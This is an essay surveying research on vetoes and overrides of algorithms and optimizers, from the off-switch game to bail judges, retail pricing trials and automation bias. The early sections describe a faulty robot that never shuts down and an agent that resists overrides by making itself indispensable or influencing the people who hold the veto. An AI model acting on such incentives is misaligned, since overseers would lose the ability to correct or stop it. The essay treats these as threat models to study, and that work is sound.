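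That advice is sensible, but it relies on the robot to detect gaps in its own knowledge. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that the test would miss. A robot's software treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The human always orders the better one. Because the robot predicts these orders perfectly, it passes the test, stops automatically obeying orders and then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down again.

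### Faulty and settled objectives

Carey mainly objects that the off-switch game's guarantee holds only if the robot reasons correctly, whereas people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function. There is also an independent 50% chance that the human's preferences make one of the available actions disastrous. In that case, the action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty robot calculates that it is worth 54.

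Both conditions hold in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it, because the faulty robot is certain that the human is wrong.

Hard-coding the robot to stop on command works better. The human can order a safe action worth 1 and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot may avoid situations in which the human can give the stop command. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes working robots shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot would lose by stopping also fails if the robot can gain even a trivial amount by avoiding the off switch.

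Carey argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that would still work if the rest of the software contained serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to ensure this.

An agent can have reason to resist a veto even when its objective is correct. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its objective as settled and expects to learn nothing from being overridden. For almost any goal, the possibility of an override then lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, so it benefits from making overrides less likely. A correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare would stop the agent from killing people, but it could still make itself indispensable or influence the few people who hold the veto so that they never use it.

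Clark's argument shows that an agent has an incentive to weaken the veto, but not how strong that incentive is. The incentive matters in practice only if the agent can find a worthwhile way to act on it. Clark also accepts that people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals. His argument is compatible with the off-switch game, in which the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to keep the veto, but it means the game's guarantee covers fewer systems.

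### A veto over an optimizer with other goals

Economists usually assume that the proposer wants something different from the person with the veto. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget. The official puts a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the voters, and if a majority rejects it, a fallback set by law applies. The voters know what each option is worth to them, and the official knows their preferences.

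Suppose a single reviewer replaces the voters and the options are numbers on a line. Her ideal is 5, she prefers options closer to it, and the optimizer aims for the highest number possible. It therefore proposes the highest number that she likes at least as much as the fallback. In the table, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, she approves when indifferent.

| Fallback | Options she would accept | Optimizer's offer | Distance from her ideal |
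|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | 0 |

The veto ensures the reviewer never ends up worse off than under the fallback. But it gives her no share of the possible gains, because every offer is as far from her ideal as the fallback. Her override rate is zero in all four rows, so it can't distinguish an optimizer that gives her exactly what she wants from one that misses by 5.

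The human does better if the optimizer's goals are less extreme. An optimizer whose ideal is 7 would offer 7 when the fallback is 0 or 2, which is only 2 away from her ideal.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in each case. They make a similar criticism of zero-base budgeting, which requires government agencies to justify their whole budget from scratch. If rejecting an agency's proposal means that an essential service gets nothing, legislators may accept a larger budget than they would if last year's spending continued by default.

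A firm weakens its veto when it loses the ability to manage without its optimizer. If Zara's managers forgot how to set clearance prices, their alternative to the system's recommendations would be worse, so they would have to accept recommendations they could once have rejected. This matters mainly when the system's objective differs from the firm's. In that case, maintaining the skill protects the firm even in years when nobody uses it.

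### When the reviewer can't judge the proposal

The guarantee that a veto holder never does worse than the fallback fails if she can't tell what a proposal is worth. Take the same reviewer, with an ideal of 5 and a fallback of 2. Suppose half of the optimizer's proposals would land at 5 and half at 10, and she can't tell them apart. Compared with the fallback, a proposal at 5 is 3 closer to her ideal and one at 10 is 2 further away. Approving everything gains her 0.5 on average, so she should approve, even though half of the proposals leave her worse off than the fallback.

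The optimizer can exploit this by making more of its proposals land at 10. She should keep approving until that share reaches 60%, when her average gain is zero. If the share rises to 80% and she still believes it is 50%, she will keep approving and lose an average of 1 per proposal. Because she can't assess individual proposals, her protection now depends on knowing the optimizer's overall record.

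An uninformed reviewer can still do well if she knows how the optimizer's goals differ from hers. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2004) analyses a principal who must choose a number and an agent who knows which number would suit her best. In a version of his example, her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agent always wants a number 20 higher. She sets the fallback at 80, the agent proposes a number, and she either accepts it or vetoes it and gets the fallback.

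Suppose the human's ideal is 30 and the agent's favourite is 20 higher, so the agent proposes 50. She knows the size of this bias, so she can work out from the proposal that her ideal is 30. She accepts, because 50 misses her ideal by 20, whereas a veto would give her 80, which misses by 50. The agent proposes its own favourite up to 80. If its favourite is higher, it proposes 80, because she would veto anything above that.

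The typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is about 17. It would be 20 if she let the agent decide everything and about 29 if she ignored it and always chose 50. The veto makes her better off even though she never uses it, because it keeps the agent from going above 80.

A more moderate fallback would undermine this arrangement. If the fallback were 50, she would infer from a proposal of 60 that her ideal is 40, and she would veto it because 50 is closer. The agent would foresee this and stop making proposals that reveal her ideal. Mylovanov shows that giving her a wider choice of replacements causes the same problem. She would overrule the agent too often to correct its bias, and both would be worse off.

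His general result, the veto-power principle, is that a principal who chooses the fallback well can use a veto to reach any outcome that a broad class of other arrangements without payments could reach. It requires that the agent's bias follow a regular pattern, such as always pointing in the same direction, and that the principal know the pattern and be able to commit to the fallback. Overseers of AI systems seldom know the direction of an optimizer's bias, let alone its size, so they can't use this method to infer the truth from its proposals.

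Even with a known bias, a veto can be worse than no veto if the fallback is badly placed. Mylovanov cites a result by the economist Dessein for this kind of model with a fixed fallback. On the 0 to 100 scale, full delegation is better when the bias is at most a third of the distance from the fallback to 100. For an agent with a bias of 20, that means any fallback of 40 or below. With a larger bias, the veto is better if the principal isn't too averse to risk.

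In the model of *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, a veto can beat full delegation whether preferences differ slightly or greatly. This happens when the agent, expecting a veto, drops poor projects it would otherwise have carried out, and when such projects are common enough. An override rate doesn't count these projects because the agent never proposes them.

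The reviewer also gains when the optimizer can't predict what she will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who is unsure what the veto holder wants. The proposer typically does best by offering her a menu of options, because a single offer is too likely to be rejected. Kartik and colleagues find that she even gets her ideal outcome in some cases. An optimizer that learned the reviewer's preferences from past overrides could go back to making a single offer that she barely accepts.

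### Combining two fallible judgments

Even when nobody has a hidden goal, a human and an algorithm can make worse decisions together than either would alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider agents who each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The estimates are calibrated, so the answer is yes in 90% of the cases where an agent gives a probability of 90%. A fixed rule turns the estimates into a decision, for example by averaging them or following the more confident agent.

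A rule provably can't guarantee at least the accuracy of the worst agent in every possible situation unless it essentially always follows the same agent. It may depart from that agent only to follow another who is completely certain.

The construction in their proof gives an example with 64 patients, some of whom are ill:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
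| 27 | 90% | 100% | Ill |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | Ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Healthy |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Ill |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Ill |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 30 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 27 of them are. The doctor and the algorithm each get 59 patients right if they decide alone and diagnose illness whenever their estimate is above 50%. Averaging their estimates gets only 58 right, because it misdiagnoses all six healthy patients. Following the more confident of the two gives the same result.

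An estimate of 90% is reliable overall but always wrong when the other estimate is 40%. No one could discover this from the doctor's record or the algorithm's record alone. Someone with a record of both estimates and the outcomes would learn to diagnose these patients as healthy, and would get all 64 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration generally requires either such data or judgments that are independent of each other.

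The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in the worst case, so averaging may still work well in many real situations. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number correct. If the score is squared error instead, averaging meets the minimum standard. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two answers. Real people are often badly calibrated, which makes the task harder.

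The exception for certainty suggests a practical way to use a veto. If the doctor decides but the algorithm overrules whenever it is certain, the pair gets 61 patients right, two more than either alone. The algorithm can also make the decisions, with a human overriding it only to correct obvious mistakes.

Such a reviewer can outperform one who catches many more faults. In the earlier example with a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −20, the reviewer who erred one time in five caught 80% of the bad actions but reduced the value from 8.5 to 7.4. A reviewer who caught only a quarter of the bad actions and never rejected a good one would raise it to 8.75 while overriding 1.25% of actions. This works only if the reviewer is right whenever they feel certain, but people can feel certain and be wrong.

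## When people override sound proposals, and what it costs

People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same rankings from the same information, such as test scores and work experience.

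Before the paid round, each participant saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for the next ten, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Choosing their own amounted to overriding the model ten times.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own. Most people who hadn't seen the model's results chose it, but those who had were much less likely to. In three of the four experiments that tested this, the same was true even of participants who had watched the model beat the human. Across all five experiments, relying on human predictions cost people between a fifth and two-fifths of their potential bonus.

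Seeing the model's results put people off using it even when its advantage in accuracy was larger. When the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, people's errors were 90% to 97% larger than the model's, compared with 15% to 29% larger in the task about business students. Confidence ratings suggest why people were put off. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own errors lowered people's confidence in themselves by less than half as much, a difference that could be due to chance.

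One explanation is that people want a nearly perfect answer and believe only a human can provide it. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people will take risks in pursuit of exceptional accuracy and may not dislike algorithms as such. Taking that risk could make sense if human predictions were worse on average but more often almost exactly right, but in the business-student task the model also came within five percentiles more often.

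### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments find that people prefer algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. They told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study.

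On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have finished at about 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 149 if they thought it came from people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when predicting which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. When Logg and her co-authors asked researchers to predict the results, the researchers expected the opposite.

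The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in the weight experiment hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the experiment compared its advice with other people's. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people chose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

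Reviewers at work are often experts who compare a proposal with their own judgment, and they see the optimizer's mistakes every week. All three make people less willing to accept an algorithm's output, so experiments on members of the public who are new to an algorithm may underestimate how many sound proposals a real reviewer will reject.

Some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. People underuse advice from any source, typically moving only 30% to 35% of the way towards it when they would do better to go halfway. Dietvorst and colleagues made the task easier for some participants by paying them for any prediction within 20 percentiles instead of five. Fewer of these participants chose the model. They had about as much confidence in it as the others did, but more confidence in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67). Showing such people their own mistakes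 didn't significantly reduce their preference for human predictions in these experiments.

### Permission to override as a condition of use

Even harmful overrides can be worth allowing if people would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They offered participants a model and truthfully told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered predictions and their own, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount.

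People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could move its predictions by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. People didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved predictions by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

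In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions than people who couldn't, because fewer of them abandoned it. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants feedback between two rounds. People who had been free to adjust the model were more willing to use it again, even after learning how far off the predictions were. Limiting the adjustments led to better predictions later than allowing unlimited ones.

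A simple calculation shows how much harm an organisation should tolerate for the sake of adoption. Suppose the algorithm beats people's own judgment by an amount *A* per decision, and users' changes lose an amount *h* per decision on average. If a share *u*₀ of people would use a fixed algorithm and a larger share *u*₁ would use an adjustable one, allowing changes is worthwhile when:

*h* / *A* < 1 − *u*₀ / *u*₁

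With the first experiment's figures of 32% and 76%, the firm does better to allow changes unless they destroy more than 58% of the algorithm's advantage. With the online experiment's 47% and 68%, the limit is about 31%. Both limits assume that people who need persuading would gain as much from the algorithm as people who don't.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let 292 people choose between equally accurate recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But their final decisions were less accurate with this control, partly because they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was badly wrong.

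Because the two sources were equally accurate, *A* was zero and switching to the algorithm couldn't improve anyone's decisions. The experiment shows that adjustments can do harm, but not that the harm would outweigh the benefit of getting people to use a better algorithm. In a summary of their study, Sele and Chugunova write that the trade-off probably depends on the algorithm's reliability, the monitor's expertise and whether the monitor can see and process the same inputs as the algorithm.

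People may also adopt an algorithm because they can override it, and then override it so often that it stops being useful. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants set prices for competing firms. In each market, two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. The algorithm had learned through simulated play to charge 4 as long as the rival did, and to charge 1 whenever the rival undercut it.

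If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that cut its price to 3 took every customer and earned 180. But if its rival was using the algorithm, the firm's best response was then to match the rival's price of 1 for one round, earning 30, before both prices returned to 4. The price cut therefore gained the firm 60 in one round and lost it 90 in the next.

Participants were more willing to adopt the algorithm when they could override its prices than when they had to give it full control. But adoption fell over five games in both cases, and by the last game prices were lower than in a group with no algorithm. Normann and colleagues attribute this to repeated overrides and to participants undercutting the algorithm's prices. Abandoning the algorithm may have been sensible, because one that tries to keep prices high is worth much less when rivals won't cooperate.

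Allowing overrides doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company that introduced software to manage its stock. A year later, its experts were overriding more than 80% of the recommendations.

The adoption argument also applies only where people can refuse to use the optimizer. At Zalando, the algorithm sets a price whether or not managers like it, so overrides there are justified only if they improve prices.

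### Car parts and fashion

Two retailers have run trials in which they blocked some overrides at random and compared the results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a chain that sells car parts. An algorithm recommended which slow-selling parts each store should stop stocking, but the chain's buyers could keep them. The buyers rejected more than half the recommendations.

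In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 parts, a retail chain ignored its buyers' overrides of the algorithm in randomly selected stores and followed them in others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But they increased profits by more than 23% on new parts whose sales were still growing, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. The overall result was negative because most parts were at a mature or declining stage, where the algorithm did better.

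New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired through a dealer, so an independent chain sees little of the early demand for parts. The manufacturers that supply the dealers do see it, and according to interviews, the chain's buyers often talked to them. This gave the buyers useful private information about new parts, but they also overrode the algorithm on many other products.

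Every store in the trial had the algorithm, so the 5.77% loss doesn't show that an override rate above 50% was past the break-even point.

Zalando ran two trials in which it blocked some or all of its managers' overrides of an algorithm's prices. The overrides could only lower prices, and each applied the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could set a different price in each. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides in advance by the difference in predicted profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. One trial, of 32,897 products in 12 countries, blocked the half predicted to be worse for 15 days. A larger trial, of about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked every override for 13 days.

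The table gives the effects of blocking on products that managers had tried to reprice.

| | Blocking the worse-ranked half | Blocking every override |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% increase probably looks so large because these products made little profit to begin with. In one half of the sample, the managers' discounts would have lost money overall.

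In the larger trial, managers overrode only about 7% of prices, and blocking those overrides had no significant effect on revenue or profit across the whole range. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half appeared to increase it, though not statistically significantly.

Managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales data. Huelden and his co-authors suggest another reason why some overrides were profitable. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, in case its forecasts are badly wrong, but managers can exceed that limit. If the manager wants a large discount and the algorithm's forecast also favours it, there is less reason to fear a mistake.

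This ranking predicted which overrides would be profitable before anyone saw the results, which suggests that a firm could block only the worst ones.

### Bail judges

Courts can't experiment on defendants as freely as shops experiment on prices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores, but that there is little evidence on when this improves their decisions. The most detailed study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), analysed 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. Judges there decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. The law directs them to release most people while minimising pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

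An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because a strict judge who detains more people usually sees less misconduct regardless of her skill. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. Angelova and her co-authors would compare that group with the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks as least risky. If 14 of those would have committed misconduct, a rate of 17.5%, the judge's choices raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but agreed with its ranking would release the 80 it ranks as least risky, so the comparison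 would show no difference.

Some of the algorithm's 80 would be people the judge had detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. For defendants below a given risk score, they looked at how misconduct varied between judges who released different shares of them, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

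On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar in the records. A court administrator who had only the override rates couldn't have told the two groups apart. Data on misconduct would have helped, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to assess each one. The 90% and 10% figures come from a statistical adjustment that accounts for this imprecision.

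Angelova and colleagues built another algorithm to find out what the better judges were doing differently. It imitated judges' decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so they must have been using other useful information. The worse judges did worse than their imitations, because whatever else they were considering made their decisions less consistent without making them more accurate.

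Judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so little of this extra information came from meeting the defendant. The report included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and warnings from pretrial staff. The worse judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and too little on warnings about aggravating factors, which predicted more.

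The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, but misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, although fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

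### Which overrides help

In some settings, the size of a change indicates whether it is likely to be an improvement. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which only large changes helped. A plausible reason is that people make large changes to a forecast when they have definite news, such as an upcoming promotion, and small ones out of habit. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a 2016 study by Tan and Staats in which only small changes helped, so large changes aren't always the better ones.

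In the adoption experiments, letting people make tiny changes was enough to persuade them to use the algorithm. A firm could copy that approach and limit every adjustment to a few per cent. But if its staff are like those in the 2009 study, the limit would prevent the large adjustments that add value and leave only small ones that don't help.

How often a person overrides can also indicate how good their decisions are, though it didn't for bail judges. Angelova and her co-authors cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. This is a pattern across managers, so a manager with a high rate might still be right about some unusual candidates.

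Evidence from medicine is also mixed. In a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification, and many doctors did no better than if they had departed at random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply to them.

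At Zara, overrides depended partly on the manager's workload. In countries where the company owned the stores, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% increase in the probability of overriding a recommendation. Managers' changes were also 22.6% larger. A longer list of prices doesn't make any single recommendation worse, so this suggests that busy managers were falling back on their old rules. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to leave more to the software when they were busy.

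Zara reduced overrides by changing what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, franchise managers accepted about 56% of recommendations, up from 46%, and overall revenue rose.

Child-welfare workers seem to have overridden more selectively. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screened calls about possible abuse or neglect. An algorithm showed them a risk score for each case. They were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

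The staff's catch rate therefore exceeded their false override rate, although that alone doesn't make overrides worthwhile if wrong scores are rare. Staff could notice some errors without being told which scores were wrong, and having to ask permission didn't stop them from acting.

### Goals that the measurements leave out

These studies judge overrides by profit, accuracy or misconduct, so some overrides that look like mistakes may be sound decisions by a reviewer who rightly considers other things too.

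This objection is fairly weak in the bail study, because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and her co-authors repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and with weights for its social cost. The findings were similar in these analyses and across defendants' race, age, education and the severity of the charge.

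These checks can't rule out every other goal a judge might have. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate keeps the number of people in jail constant, but not the harm jail does to them. One defendant might lose a job or custody of a child while another loses neither. A judge who considered these harms could accept slightly more misconduct and still make better decisions overall. But that wouldn't explain why the worse judges detained low-risk people after hearing about somebody else's crime, which serves no obvious purpose.

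Sentencing judges have more freedom to consider other goals. Lee and her co-authors describe a Virginia study in which Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may reasonably believe that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than an older person who committed the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend.

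A measure of accuracy can also miss fairness between groups. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their own judgment alongside an algorithm to decide which cases to investigate. According to a study by Cheng and colleagues, the workers' decisions reduced the gap between the selection rates for Black and white children's cases to 9%, from the 20% it would have been under the algorithm alone.

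Discretion can also make disparities worse. Albright studied a Kentucky reform that gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Although a reviewer may be promoting fairness, the effect of overrides on fairness therefore needs to be measured rather than assumed.

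University admissions have no agreed measure of a correct decision. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, admissions officers saw a score predicting each applicant's chance of admission. Each score came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on the model. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of getting in.

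Counting every rejected high scorer and every accepted low scorer as an override would reveal little if officers would have made the same decisions whatever the scores. It would also be hard to call any of those decisions wrong, because the university wanted a class that met several competing goals. The scores may still have served one of their purposes, which was to help officers decide which applications to read first.

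The main concern about the retail trials is that they may have been too short. When Zalando blocked the worse-ranked overrides, it sold 65% fewer units of the affected products over 15 days. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and clothes that don't sell this month may need a larger discount later. The trial can't show how much of the extra profit would have remained at the end of the season. The car-parts trial is less open to this objection because it lasted a year.

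Whether a proposal is sound can depend on whose goals count. In the pricing experiment, participants who overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices reduced the firms' combined profits, and customers paid less. A competition regulator would therefore consider the algorithm's high price a faulty proposal, even though it was sound for the firms.

If reviewers have another legitimate goal, the measured loss is what they give up to pursue it. The car-parts chain could ask whether anything its buyers achieved by keeping old parts was worth 5.77% of its profitability. For the bail judges, the loss was 2.4 more cases of misconduct for every 100 people released.

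## Why reviewers let faulty proposals through

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and approve proposals they should have overridden. Psychologists began measuring this in flight simulators because the aviation industry was giving computers more of a pilot's work.

### Complacency

For *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed.

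In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, an automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied. The researchers called this complacency.

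The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So complacency seems to come from how people divide their attention, and a busy person may reasonably give less of it to a machine that behaves predictably. Most reviewers have other work to do. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is usually also thinking about the program, and Zara's managers had hundreds of other prices to set.

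The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can affect even people who are paying attention. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students had to track a moving target with a joystick and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when an event occurred and how to respond.

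The aid failed to flag six events and gave the wrong instruction during six others. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of them. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

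On average, these students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of the events, and about 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students guessed about 81% and 82%. People can therefore underestimate an algorithm, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion, and still follow it when they have better information in front of them. A survey of how much reviewers trust an optimizer wouldn't measure how carefully they check it.

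The aid was still useful overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If every event matters equally, the aid gains 11 correct responses and loses 6. It would do more harm than good if a mistake on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on the others. That could easily be true in a real cockpit, where the events a computer handles badly may also be the unusual and dangerous ones.

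*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The bias is therefore not limited to students taking part in studies for course credit, who have less reason to be careful than pilots do.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even without a machine to make them complacent. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment that Wolfe and his colleagues published in 2005, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When 2% of images contained a tool rather than 50%, the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools and raised fewer false alarms, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports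 that reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task.

Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Wolfe and his colleagues asked radiologists to read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, so the added cases hardly changed how often it appeared. The radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers, more than twice the share they missed when half the cases had cancer.

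Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People may miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them from non-targets, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. Rarity raised the amount of evidence people wanted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because small studies reported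 the most extreme effects, which could mean that some small studies with weaker results went unpublished.

The effect was also much stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that they were right to report nothing. Without feedback, the effect can even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items without feedback. As one category became rarer, people started to include items in it that they would previously have left out.

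How quickly reviewers get feedback may help predict which of them will become lax. A programmer who approves a command usually sees within seconds that nothing has gone wrong, much as in the laboratory. A judge who releases a defendant may hear nothing for months, so the judge should be less likely to become lax but also slower to learn from mistakes.

### Better optimizers can have lower catch rates

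As an optimizer improves, its faults become rarer and people have less reason to watch it. Even an ideal reviewer may then catch a smaller share of the faults that remain.

Suppose the reviewer rates how suspicious each proposal looks. Faulty proposals rate two standard deviations higher than sound ones on average, with some overlap. As in the earlier examples, a sound proposal adds 10 and a faulty one subtracts 50. An overridden proposal adds and subtracts nothing. The best policy is to override any proposal with more than a one-in-six chance of being faulty. When faults are rarer, a proposal has to look more suspicious to reach that threshold.

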